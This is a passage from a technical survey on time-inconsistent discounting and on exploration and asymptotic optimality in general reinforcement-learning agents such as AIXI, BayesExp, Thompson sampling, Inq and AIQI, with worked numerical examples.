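An agent that follows the naive policy does not prepare for its preferences to change, because it assumes that its later selves will keep to its current plan. It recalculates the expectimax formula at every step with that step's discount weights. An agent that follows the precommitted policy always keeps to the plan that was optimal under the first step's weights. An agent that follows a subgame-perfect policy predicts what its later selves will do and picks the best action given that prediction. Every later self does the same, so no single self would gain by deviating from the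 policy alone. Economists call such an agent sophisticated.

### An example with three outcomes

In an example by Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1 and get nothing afterwards, or take a reward of 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at step 2 and then nothing, or 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. At age 1, it weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At age 2, it weights rewards at the last two steps by 3 and 1. These weights are larger than the theory allows, but dividing them all by the same constant would not change any choice.

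| Rewards | Value at age 1 | Value at age 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The naive agent continues at step 1 because it expects the last outcome, worth 9. At step 2 it prefers to take the 3 at once, so it ends up with an outcome that was worth 5 at the start. An agent that foresees this takes the 4 immediately, for a value of 8. The precommitted agent gets the last outcome, for a value of 9.

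Foresight makes a difference only if the agent can act on it. In *Sophisticated present bias*, Collins describes a choice between 100 dollars in one week and 110 dollars in two weeks. After one week, the naive and the sophisticated agent both take the 100 dollars, though only the sophisticated agent expected to.

Foresight can make an agent worse off. Suppose an agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward is 0.2, 0.35, 0.6 or 1.0 at steps 1 to 4. At each step, the agent gives full weight to the current reward and half weight to any later one. A naive agent plans at steps 1 and 2 to wait for the last reward, which it values at 0.5, but at step 3 it takes 0.6 instead. A sophisticated agent works backwards. It knows that it would collect at step 3, so at step 2 waiting would be worth only 0.3 and it would collect 0.35. Waiting at step 1 is therefore worth 0.175, so it collects 0.2 immediately.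 Under the weights of step 1, the naive agent gets 0.3, the sophisticated agent gets 0.2, and an agent precommitted to waiting for the last reward gets 0.5.

### A game between the agent's selves

To define the subgame-perfect policy exactly, Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent as a series of players, one for each time step. Player $t$ chooses only the action at step $t$, and judges the whole sequence of rewards by the weights of age $t$. A policy $\pi$ is subgame-perfect if

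$$V_t^{\pi}(h_{<t}) \ge V_t^{\tilde\pi}(h_{<t})$$

for every step $t$, every history $h_{<t}$, and every policy $\tilde\pi$ that differs from $\pi$ only at step $t$. The condition also covers histories that the policy never produces. In the example above, the sophisticated agent never reaches the choice at step 2, but what it would do there determines what it does at step 1.

If the game has a last step, backward induction can find such a policy. The last player has no successors to consider, the player before it can predict what the last one will do, and so on back to step 1. This method has nowhere to start in an endless game, and some endless games have no subgame-perfect equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this game has one whenever the conditions that guarantee an optimal policy hold for every player's weights.

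The proof starts from finite games. For each $n$, set all rewards after step $n$ to zero, and let $\pi_n$ be a policy that backward induction finds for this game. The policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ may all be different. But with finitely many actions and observations, there are only finitely many ways to behave up to any given step, so infinitely many of these policies must agree on the first action. Among those, infinitely many agree on everything up to step 2, and so on. This defines a limit policy $\pi$ such that, for any step, infinitely many of the $\pi_n$ agree with $\pi$ up to that step. In mathematical terms, the set of policies is compact.

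Suppose that some player could gain $\delta$ by departing alone from $\pi$. We can choose a large $n$ for which $\pi_n$ agrees with $\pi$ until very late. The two policies and the two games then differ only so late that the rewards affected are worth almost nothing to this player. The player could therefore gain almost $\delta$ by departing alone from $\pi_n$ in the finite game, which is impossible because $\pi_n$ is an equilibrium there.

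If the discount is time-consistent, all players rank the policies the same way, and the naive, precommitted and subgame-perfect policies have the same value.

### More than one equilibrium

The main difficulty with subgame-perfect policies is that there may be several, with different rewards. This happens in the earlier example of the agent with a constant horizon of 2 that can collect a reward of $t/(t+1)$ once and, under the naive policy, never does. In the game, player $t$ waits if the next player is going to collect, because the next reward is slightly larger. If the next player is going to wait, player $t$ collects, because any later reward is beyond its horizon. Every second player therefore collects, so there are exactly two equilibria. The agent gets 1/2 at step 1 if the players at odd steps collect, and 2/3 at step 2 if the players at even steps collect.

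In the finite games used in the existence proof, rewards stop after step $n$. The player at step $n$ collects, the one before it waits, the one before that collects, and so on. This gives one equilibrium for odd $n$ and the other for even $n$. The policies $\pi_n$ therefore alternate as $n$ grows, and the proof has to select a subsequence that converges.

A longer horizon allows more equilibria. With a horizon of $H$ steps, the players who collect must be exactly $H$ steps apart, so there are $H$ equilibria. For $H = 1{,}000$, the agent's reward can range from 1/2 to 0.999, depending on which equilibrium it follows.

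Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first player could choose the equilibrium, since it moves first, and would pick the one with the reward of 2/3. But the player at step 2 can reason the same way. The rest of the game also has two equilibria, and this player prefers the one in which it waits and the next player collects 3/4. If every player chooses its favourite equilibrium, nobody ever collects, just as under the naive policy. The first player's choice helps only if it binds later players, which amounts to precommitment.

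Lattimore and Hutter also state that the equilibrium is unique if every player assigns different values to any two policies. Strict preferences between outcomes guarantee uniqueness in a game with a last step, but not in an endless one. Suppose the agent in the example also gives weights of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on to rewards two, three, four and more steps away. Then no player is indifferent between two collection dates, but the same two equilibria remain.

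Economists often consider only Markov-perfect equilibria, in which each player's action depends only on the current state. *Value Maximization under Stochastic Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2024) uses this restriction for a company's investment decisions. The restriction doesn't help here, because the state includes the reward on offer, which shows whether the step is odd or even.

### Equilibria that maximise no discounted sum

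Lattimore and Hutter prove that there isn't always a single list of weights that makes a subgame-perfect policy optimal. If there were, computing such a policy would be easier. In their counterexample, the agent first lands in one of two places at random. From then on, the agent's weights are those of the earlier example, moved one step later.

The first place offers the same choices as the earlier example, so the agent takes the 4 at once. The second place is identical except that the tempting reward is 1 instead of 3. Without the temptation, the agent can rely on its next self to continue, so it turns down the 4 and gets 1, 1 and 3. The agent therefore prefers 4 to the sequence 1, 1, 3 at the first place and does the opposite at the second. A single list of weights ranks these two outcomes the same way at both places.

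The published example has a small gap, because an agent with weights in the ratio 3:3:2 would be indifferent between the two outcomes, so the equilibrium policy would be one of its optimal policies. Raising the immediate reward in the second place from 4 to 4.2 closes the gap. The agent in the example still refuses the reward, because it values 4.2 at 8.4 and the alternative at 9. Unless all the weights are zero, it can't be optimal to take 4 but refuse 4.2 when the alternative is the same.

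### Is equilibrium the right standard?

In the example with three outcomes, the subgame-perfect policy is worse than the precommitted one for both players whose weights are given. The first player values the sequence 1, 1, 3 at 9 and the immediate 4 at 8. The second values them at 6 and 0. They miss the better outcome only because the second player would take the 3 instead if it had the chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls this kind of situation a dynamic choice problem, in which a series of choices serves a person badly even though each choice seems well suited to their concerns.

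The argument for equilibrium is that it never requires an agent to act against its current preferences. Lattimore and Hutter describe it as a policy the players could agree on and would later have no reason to break. They consider it arguably rational for an agent that knows exactly how its weights will change, but they doubt that an agent should always follow it. They see the lack of uniqueness as another reason to give agents time-consistent discounts.

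The argument for precommitment is that no other policy has a higher value under the first step's weights. People often need a device to precommit, such as an empty drinks cabinet. If, at step 1, the agent in the example could remove the tempting option, its value would rise from 8 to 9. A unit of current reward has weight 2, so the agent would give up almost half a unit to do this. A naive agent would give up nothing, because it already expects 9. If such a device is available, using it is part of the subgame-perfect policy, so the two standards don't conflict.

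They do conflict if no device is available. Philosophers who think an agent should keep to its plan anyway call this resolute choice. At step 2, the resolute agent would rather take the 3, and its only reason not to is its earlier decision. This is less of a problem for a computer program, because its designer can make it use the first step's weights permanently. By the characterisation theorem, the program then has a time-consistent discount.

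But it's not clear why the weights from the first step should govern every later choice. At step 100, a precommitted agent with hyperbolic weights and $\kappa = \beta = 1$ gives a reward about 1% less weight if it arrives one step later. An identical agent that starts at step 100 gives it 50% less. The two could face the same choice and decide differently only because one started earlier. A designer may want this if the first step's weights express the purpose of the program. It's harder to defend for people, whose first preferences are not obviously better than their later ones.

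### The cost of computing an equilibrium

Gan and colleagues studied equilibria for agents with geometric weights whose factor $g$ changes from step to step. They considered Markov decision processes with finitely many states and assumed that $g$ converges.

In one of their examples, the agent's discount factor is 0.1 at the first step and 0.8 at all later ones. In the starting state the agent can stay for a reward of 4, make a detour that gives 0 now and 10 on the way back, or leave for good, which gives 4 now and 3 at every later step. With a constant factor of 0.1, the agent would always stay, for a value of 4.44. With a constant factor of 0.8, it would make the detour repeatedly, for a value of 22.2. The first player knows that if it stays, the next player will start a detour and get 0, so staying is worth only 4.10. Leaving is worth 4.33, so it leaves, which an agent with either constant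 factor would not do. The later players then get 3 at every step, which they value at 15, instead of the detours they value at 22.2.

Their proof that an equilibrium exists also provides a way to compute one, unlike Lattimore and Hutter's. Substantially different policies tie for best at only finitely many values of $g$. If the limit of the factor isn't one of these values, all players from some step $T$ onwards agree on the best policy. One can then fix this policy from $T$ onwards and use backward induction for the earlier steps.

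Gan and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given first action belongs to some equilibrium is EXPTIME-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve in exponential time. It follows, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time. With a constant discount factor, however, an optimal policy can be found in polynomial time.

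The problem is hard even if the discount factor is constant up to step $T$ and zero afterwards. In the proof, every state offers a bait, a large reward followed one step later by an even larger penalty. Players with a factor of zero always take the bait and earlier players never do, so the earlier players in effect face an ordinary task with a deadline. Finding the best first action in such a task is EXPTIME-complete if $T$ is written in binary. A deadline of a billion steps can be written in 30 bits, but backward induction needs a billion rounds. The hardness disappears if the input has to be as long as $T$.

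An approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own choice, can be easier to find. Such an equilibrium exists whenever the factor converges, even if several policies tie at the limit. If the limit is below 1 by a known margin, one can find a step after which the factor hardly changes, treat it as constant from then on, and work backwards. The running time grows with the square of the number of steps before that point, so the method is fast if the factor settles quickly. Ignoring distant rewards would not be enough, because infinitely many players would remain, each depending on the ones after it.

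### Hyperbolic weights in deep reinforcement learning

Standard learning algorithms depend on the Bellman recursion, which doesn't work for hyperbolic weights. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, avoided this problem by building hyperbolic weights from geometric ones. For $\kappa = \beta = 1$ and a delay of $d$ steps,

$$\int_0^1 g^{\,d}\,dg = \frac{1}{1+d}$$

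so the hyperbolic weight is the average of the geometric weights over all factors between 0 and 1. Weighted averages give the hyperbolic weights for other values of $\kappa$. For any fixed policy, the hyperbolic value is therefore an average of geometric values.

Their agent uses a neural network that estimates the value of each action for several geometric discount factors at once. It learns each estimate by Q-learning, a standard method that assumes the agent will behave optimally after the action. The agent then takes the action with the highest weighted sum of estimates. The weights are the same at every step, so this policy is closest to the naive policy.

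Averaging the best value for each geometric discount factor can lead to a different policy from the naive one, because the best later choice may depend on the factor. Suppose an action leads to a choice between a reward of 0.6 after one step and a reward of 1 after three steps. With hyperbolic weights these are worth 0.30 and 0.25, so a naive hyperbolic agent values the action at 0.30. But the later reward is worth more under geometric factors above 0.77, and averaging the best value for each factor gives 0.34. An agent that uses this average would turn down an immediate reward of 0.32, which the naive agent would take.

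The hyperbolic agent did better than Rainbow, a strong standard agent, on 14 of 19 Atari games. But a version that learned with all the discount factors and acted on only one did nearly as well, so most of the gain seems to come from learning about several time scales at once, and little from hyperbolic choices. Fedus and colleagues also tested the value estimates in a simple environment where the agent chooses between paths of different lengths. The hyperbolic estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single factor they tried. The agent makes only one decision there, so the test can't show whether it keeps to its plans.

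### Precommitment on 50 Atari games

Moghimi and colleagues object that with fixed weights, the agent restarts its clock at every step. In their own method, from February 2026, the weight of each geometric factor changes over time. If factor $g_i$ has weight $w_i$ at the start, its weight $t$ steps later is

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{w_i\, g_i^{\,t}}{\sum_j w_j\, g_j^{\,t}}$$

This shifts weight towards the larger discount factors, so the agent becomes more patient. For example, with equal initial weights on factors of 0.5 and 0.9, delaying a reward by one step multiplies its weight by 0.70 at the start and by 0.88 five steps later. The agent also receives the step number as an input.

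This method is meant to find the precommitted policy. Moghimi and colleagues call it time-consistent, but they note that it finds an optimal plan "under the assumption of pre-commitment".

The policy an algorithm learns also depends on which next action it uses to update its estimates. In Q-learning with several discount factors, the estimate for each factor can be updated using the action that is best for that factor. Moghimi and colleagues instead use one action for all factors, the one with the highest weighted sum of estimates, so that all the estimates refer to the same policy. If an algorithm uses a shared action but keeps the weights fixed, it evaluates each choice on the assumption that later selves will follow their own preferences. Any policy it settles on is then subgame-perfect, apart from approximation errors.

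| Next action in the update | Weights of the factors | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Each factor's own best action | Fixed | Approximately naive |
| One shared action | Fixed | Subgame-perfect, if learning settles |
| One shared action | Change over time | Precommitted |

Moghimi and colleagues compare their agent with a fixed-weight variant of the same method. If the variant also uses a shared action, it is closer to an equilibrium agent than to a naive one.

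Learning may not converge, because there may be no equilibrium in which the agent chooses each action from the state alone, without randomness. *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026) and *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) study versions of the problem that reward some randomness in the agent's choices. Lesmana and Pun (2021) earlier worked on learning equilibria for finite-horizon tasks in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress in continuous time as still very limited.

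The framework of Moghimi and colleagues also covers attitudes to risk. The agent tracks the rewards it has already received, because these can affect which gambles it should accept. In a grid world with six targets, each of the six combinations of three attitudes to risk and two discounts has a different best target. Replacing geometric weights with hyperbolic ones makes a risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target but both risk-averse agents choose a more distant one. This is because the hyperbolic weights fall faster at first and more slowly later.

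In another experiment, an agent invests money and can pay for one goal after 15 periods and another, worth twice as much, after 30. The risk-neutral hyperbolic agent achieved the early goal in 44% of simulations, compared with 28% for a geometric agent with $g = 0.99$. This shows that the hyperbolic agent is more impatient. Moghimi and colleagues interpret it as a sign of preference reversals, but it doesn't show that, because rewards arrive on only two dates. Only the ratio of the two discount weights matters, and a geometric agent with $g \approx 0.977$ would have the same ratio.

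The Atari experiments used risk-neutral agents, with three training runs of 40 million frames for each of 50 games. The table compares the precommitted agent with four others.

| Compared with | Games in which the precommitted agent did better | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 39 | 18.1% |
| Fixed weights, with the step number as an input | 33 | 8.0% |
| Ten factors, acting on the largest | 36 | 17.0% |
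| One geometric factor, 0.99 | 40 | 51.3% |

The mean improvement over the fixed-weight agent was 39.9%, but only 15.7% over the version that also received the step number. Some of the advantage therefore seems to come from knowing the step number. Neither geometric agent received it, so the comparisons with them don't isolate the effect of the discount.

The scores are also undiscounted totals of a game's rewards, which are clipped so that large gains count no more than small ones. The lack of discounting may favour patient agents. With exact hyperbolic weights and the $\kappa = 0.05$ of these experiments, a one-step delay reduces a reward's weight by 4.8% at the start. After 200 steps, the reduction is 0.5% for a precommitted agent but still 4.8% for a fixed-weight agent. The precommitted agent's higher scores are good evidence that the method helps on Atari games, but they don't measure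 how well either agent satisfies its own changing preferences.

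## How the horizon limits exploration and learning

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to give up some reward now to find out whether it could earn more later. Its discount weights determine how much the later reward is worth, so they also determine how much it explores. AIμ never faces this choice because it already knows its environment. At every step, a Bayesian agent such as AIXI explores only if it expects the discounted gain to exceed the reward it gives up.

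### One untried arm

In a two-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, an agent pulls one of two arms at each step. Suppose one arm is safe and always pays 0.6. The agent has never tried the other arm, and believes there is a 0.1 probability that it always pays 1 and a 0.9 probability that it always pays 0. Pulling the untried arm once reveals which is true, and the agent can then stay with the better arm.

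Compared with never trying the arm, pulling it at step $k$ costs $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$ on average at that step. It then gains $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$ on average at every later step. Trying is better than never trying if

$$0.5\,\gamma_k < 0.04\,\Gamma_{k+1}$$

For geometric weights, $\Gamma_{k+1}/\gamma_k = g/(1-g)$, so the condition is $g > 25/27$, or about 0.926. With $g = 0.9$, trying the unknown arm has a normalised value of 0.586, compared with 0.6 for staying with the safe arm, so the agent stays. The safe arm provides no evidence about the other one, and the agent discounts delay the same way at every step, so it never tries the unknown arm. If that arm is the good one, the agent receives 0.4 less reward per step than it could, for ever.

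For power weights with $\beta = 2$, trying becomes better than never trying at step 13. But the agent can also wait. Putting the pull off by one step moves the cost of 0.5 from step $k$ to step $k+1$ and gives up the gain of 0.04 at step $k+1$. Trying now is therefore better than trying at the next step if

$$0.5\,\gamma_k < 0.54\,\gamma_{k+1}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \frac{\gamma_{k+1}}{\gamma_k} > \frac{25}{27}$$

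The ratio is $(k/(k+1))^2$, which is 0.925 at step 25 and 0.927 at step 26. The power agent tries the arm at step 26, as it had planned from the start.

A hyperbolic agent with $\kappa = 1$ and $\beta = 2$ has the same weights at step 1, so it also plans to try the arm at step 26. At step 2, it plans to try it at step 27. If it follows the naive policy, it always plans to explore 25 steps later and never does.

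In most bandits the rewards are random, so one pull isn't enough, but the same limit applies. Lattimore and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent with geometric weights can lose a fixed amount per step forever in such problems, while other algorithms have total losses that grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. After some exploration, the agent has no incentive to learn more, because the rewards from extra knowledge would come too late.

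### Asymptotic optimality

Refusing to explore may be the right decision given the agent's prior and discount. To ask whether an agent learns to act well in every environment, one needs a different standard. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, compare the agent's value with the best value still available after the same history, dividing both by the total remaining weight. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap disappears in every environment $\mu$ of a class:

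$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap disappears:

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\right] \to 0$$

A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of its time they take up shrinks to zero. Neither definition limits how long learning may take. In the bandit above, the power agent meets both definitions, but the geometric agent with $g = 0.9$ meets neither, because its gap stays at 0.4 if the untried arm is good.

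### Why a growing horizon helps

Hutter's 2002 paper uses a stricter standard. A policy is self-optimising if the gap disappears even when a different policy chose all the earlier actions. Such an agent must be able to take over from one that never tried the second arm and still do almost as well as if it had known everything.

As with long-run average reward, the Bayesian agent meets this standard in every environment of a class if any policies do. Hutter then considered MDPs in which some policy visits every state infinitely often, a weaker condition than requiring this of every policy, but enough to exclude traps. Self-optimising policies exist for these MDPs if the discount weights have a finite total and

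$$\frac{\gamma_{k+1}}{\gamma_k} \to 1$$

The effective horizon grows without limit when the ratio of each discount weight to the previous one approaches 1. Power and subgeometric weights satisfy this condition, but geometric weights don't, because their ratio stays at $g < 1$.

The proof uses a policy that acts at random for a while, estimates how the environment works, and then follows the best plan under those estimates. This works only if the random phase takes up a negligible share of the remaining discount weight. With the weights $1/(t(t+1))$, a million random steps at age one billion use 0.1% of the remaining weight. With $g = 0.99$, just 100 random steps use 63% of it at any age.

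For an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and no other discounting, Hutter's proof also shows how much to explore. Exploring at random for $n$ steps uses a share $n/m$ of the lifetime and leaves an estimation error of about $1/\sqrt n$. The two balance when $n$ is about $m^{2/3}$. Apart from constants that depend on the environment, an agent with a million steps should explore for about 10,000 of them and lose about 1%.

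These results don't extend to AIXI's full class of computable environments. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is weakly asymptotically optimal in that class, contrary to Hutter's conjecture that AIXI was. Orseau's 2013 paper assumes a computable horizon function, which means a program can compute how far ahead the agent looks at each age. The main step of the proof is to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments.

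A variant of the bandit shows how this can happen with geometric weights. Suppose the second arm gives no reward at first but may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown later step. The total prior weight of start dates after step $t$ shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, while each test still loses 0.6 in reward. Eventually the expected gain from another test is too small to justify that loss, so the agent stops testing and never finds out if the arm starts giving reward later.

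### When the horizon is too long

Lattimore and Hutter then asked whether any agent, Bayesian or not, could do better. They considered all deterministic computable environments and discount functions whose tails are finite and never reach zero. For deterministic policies and computable discount functions, they proved that:

- no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal;
- no computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal;
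- with the weights $1/(t(t+1))$, no policy of any kind is weakly asymptotically optimal.

With geometric weights, however, they constructed a weakly optimal policy that explores at random and isn't computable.

The argument against strong optimality uses an environment that gives a reward of 0.5 for going up and 0 for going down. Suppose the discount factor is $g = 0.9$. Going down three times in a row lowers the agent's value from 0.5 to at most 0.36, so a strongly optimal agent can do this only finitely often. Now consider a second environment that is identical until the agent has made its last such run. From then on, going down three times in a row gives a reward of 1 for the third move and for every later move down. The agent never discovers this, so its value stays at or below 0.5, although going down every time would give a value of 0.81.

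Weak optimality allows occasional long runs, so the argument about the weights $1/(t(t+1))$ has to make each run lose the agent more reward. With these weights, at any step $t$, half of the remaining weight falls on step $2t$ and later. In the argument, going down gives a reward of 0.25, and the hidden reward appears only after the agent has gone down at every step from some step $t$ to step $2t$. If there is no hidden reward and the agent completes such runs infinitely often, its average value over its whole life is at least 1/64 below the optimum at the end of each run, however rare the runs are. If the agent eventually stops completing them, it misses the hidden reward where one exists, and gets at most 0.5 when at least 0.625 was available.

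A long horizon therefore reduces the relative loss of reward from a given amount of exploration, but it also makes distant rewards matter, and finding them can require exploring for as long as the horizon itself. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, this exploration takes up a fixed share of the agent's life. Lattimore and Hutter expect the impossibility result to hold for other computable discounts with such horizons.

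Their policy for geometric weights keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step $n$, it also has a $1/n$ probability of starting a burst of random actions that lasts $\log n$ steps. The bursts eventually become longer than the fixed horizon, but the share of time the agent spends on them shrinks toward zero. With natural logarithms, the agent spends about 95 of its first million steps exploring.

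This guarantee does not cover any realistic lifetime. To correct a mistake, the agent may have to find the truly optimal sequence of actions by chance. With $g = 0.9$ and a tolerance of 0.01, that can mean making 45 correct choices in a row. If there are two actions, the probability of this is one in 35 trillion. The number of bursts by step $n$ grows only as $\ln n$.

The proof that no computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal uses an environment that simulates the agent, as does the proof that no program computes AIXI. However, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives a limit-computable agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal.

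### Exploring for one horizon at a time

A random burst is a wasteful way to explore. BayesExp, from Tor Lattimore's 2013 doctoral thesis, explores when it expects to learn something. It measures learning by information gain, which is the change in its beliefs between a history $h$ and a longer history $h'$:

$$\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M} w(\nu\mid h')\,\log\frac{w(\nu\mid h')}{w(\nu\mid h)}$$

According to Aslanides's master's thesis on AIXIjs, the algorithm's agent normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy but also calculates how much information it could expect to gain. If this amount exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, the agent follows the most informative policy for one effective horizon, $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$. The threshold falls towards zero over time.

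In the first bandit, pulling the untried arm yields 0.47 bits of information on average. With a threshold of $1/t$ bits, BayesExp tries the arm at step 3, even if $g = 0.9$ and the Bayes-optimal agent would never try it. BayesExp then stays in its exploration phase for 11 steps, although it learned everything from the first pull.

If the prior has finite entropy, the agent can gain only a finite amount of information, so exploration phases become ever rarer. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) explains that, between these phases, the agent has roughly accurate beliefs about the effects of every course of action. BayesExp is therefore weakly asymptotically optimal even in stochastic environments, but only if $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/t$, the length of an exploration phase divided by the agent's age, goes to zero. With $g = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_t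 = 1/t$, a phase lasts 66 steps at age 1,000 and only 132 at age one million, so the condition holds. With the weights $1/(t(t+1))$, even a threshold of one half requires a phase as long as the agent's life so far, so the condition fails.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) proved minimax bounds on sample complexity for a related combination of Bayesian planning and exploration. Roughly, these bounds limit how many steps the agent spends acting badly, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

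Thompson sampling explores because it draws an environment at random from its beliefs and plans for that environment for a block of $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, which is one effective horizon. In the bandit, it draws the good hypothesis with probability 0.1, so it first tries the arm on the tenth draw on average, whatever its discount function. If the arm gives no reward, the agent keeps pulling it until the block ends. With $g = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_t = 0.01$, a block has 44 steps and the agent loses 26.4 in total reward, compared with 0.6 for an agent that stops after one pull.

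Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that the expected gap goes to zero in every environment of a countable class that the prior covers:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\right] \to 0$$

This is asymptotic optimality in mean, which allows bad mistakes forever if their probability goes to zero. The theorem covers every discount function with a finite total and has no condition on the horizon, so it includes the weights $1/(t(t+1))$. The impossibility result for those weights does not contradict the theorem, because it concerns deterministic policies. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic agent that is optimal in mean would also be strongly optimal.

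Thompson sampling explores only what would be optimal in some environment to which it assigns positive probability. If the bandit had another arm that paid either 0.1 or 0.2, BayesExp would eventually pull it to learn which, while Thompson sampling would not.

Thompson sampling can still explore far too much by Bayesian standards. Leike and colleagues consider a bandit with one safe arm that gives a reward slightly below 1 and many other arms, of which one gives exactly 1 and the rest give 0. Suppose there are 100 other arms, the safe arm gives 0.95, and the discount factor $g$ is 0.9. Over 100 steps, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the safe arm and loses 5 in total compared with always pulling the best arm. Thompson sampling has to try about 50 arms to find the best one, and loses about 50 even if it leaves each wrong arm after one pull.

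### Strong optimality by chance

Lattimore and Hutter's argument against strong optimality requires a last exploratory run. A randomising agent can avoid having one by exploring with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. The probability goes to zero, but the agent never stops exploring.

Thompson sampling is random too, but it isn't strongly optimal, because it follows each hypothesis it draws for a whole block of steps. Leike and colleagues give an example with geometric weights in which a two-step detour might lead to something better. The agent starts the detour whenever it draws a hypothesis in which the detour does lead to something better. After the first step, turning back would be better than continuing by at least $(g-g^2)/2$, or 0.045 for $g = 0.9$, and this happens infinitely often.

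Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, found an agent without this weakness, called Inq. It considers informative expeditions of every length $m$ but decides afresh at each step whether to continue. For each expedition of length $m$ it might start or continue, the probability of taking the next step is at most

$$\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}$$

and falls to zero as the expected information gain does. For a three-step expedition the limit is 1/36 per step, so choosing that expedition three times in succession has a probability of at most 1 in 46,656. Inq is therefore never likely to be stuck in a long expedition, yet it has some chance of completing every one.

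If Inq's effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ is bounded for every $\varepsilon$, its value approaches the optimum with probability 1 in every computable environment, including stochastic ones. Geometric discount weights meet this condition, but subgeometric and power weights don't.

### AIQI and its fixed return

AIQI, the model-free agent that Kim and Lee presented in 2026, explores more simply. It chooses the action with the highest predicted return, except that with a small fixed probability $\tau$ it acts at random. The return it predicts covers a fixed number of steps $H$:

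$$R_{t,H} = (1-g)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} g^k\,r_{t+k}$$

AIQI rounds the $H$-step return down to a multiple of $1/M$. It learns the return of step $t$ only after all $H$ rewards have arrived, so it uses $N \ge H$ separate predictors in rotation, each covering every $N$th step.

With probability 1, AIQI eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value, apart from excursions that die away. Besides the right hypotheses about its own returns, Kim and Lee's theorem requires

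$$\tau \le \frac{\varepsilon(1-g)}{10}, \qquad M \ge \frac{10}{\varepsilon(1-g)}, \qquad N \ge H + \log_g\frac{\varepsilon}{5}$$

and $H$ must be long enough to leave out at most a share $\varepsilon(1-g)/10$ of the weight. For $g = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, AIQI may act at random on at most one step in 10,000, and needs 10,000 levels of return, a horizon of 917 steps and 1,307 predictors. Kim and Lee's experiments with a computable version used far smaller settings. Two of the three tasks had nine levels, for which the theorem's margin exceeds 1, the largest gap there can be. Those runs therefore don't test the guarantee.

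The fixed $H$ also restricts the discount. Kim and Lee extend the theorem beyond geometric weights, but only if

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\frac{\gamma_{t+1}}{\gamma_t} < \lambda \quad\text{for some } \lambda < 1$$

Hutter's theorem requires the same ratio to approach 1, so no discount function satisfies both conditions. With the weights $1/(t(t+1))$, when the agent is one million steps old, a return summed over the next 917 steps covers less than 0.1% of the remaining weight.

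AIQI isn't self-optimising even where AIXI is. Suppose it watches another agent whose tasks each consist of several actions. Completing the right sequence earns a reward of 1, starting it and then making a mistake earns 0, and starting with any other action earns 0.2. If the other agent completes only a tenth of the sequences it starts, AIQI learns that starting one earns 0.1 on average, and avoids it. AIXI would learn how the task works, and could then complete the sequence itself.

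### Regret and recovery

Asymptotic optimality compares discounted values, but a designer may care about the total reward an agent collects. Leike and colleagues define regret as the undiscounted reward an agent can expect to lose over its first $m$ steps, compared with the best policy for those steps. They prove that if a policy is asymptotically optimal in mean, as Thompson sampling is, and two further conditions hold, its regret grows more slowly than $m$, so its average loss per step goes to zero.

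One is that the environment must be recoverable:

$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\mu}\!\left[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\!\left[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\right]\right| \to 0$$

Here $\pi^*_\mu$ is the optimal policy. An agent that behaves as badly as possible until step $t$ and then switches to the optimal policy must have almost as good a future as one that acted optimally all along.

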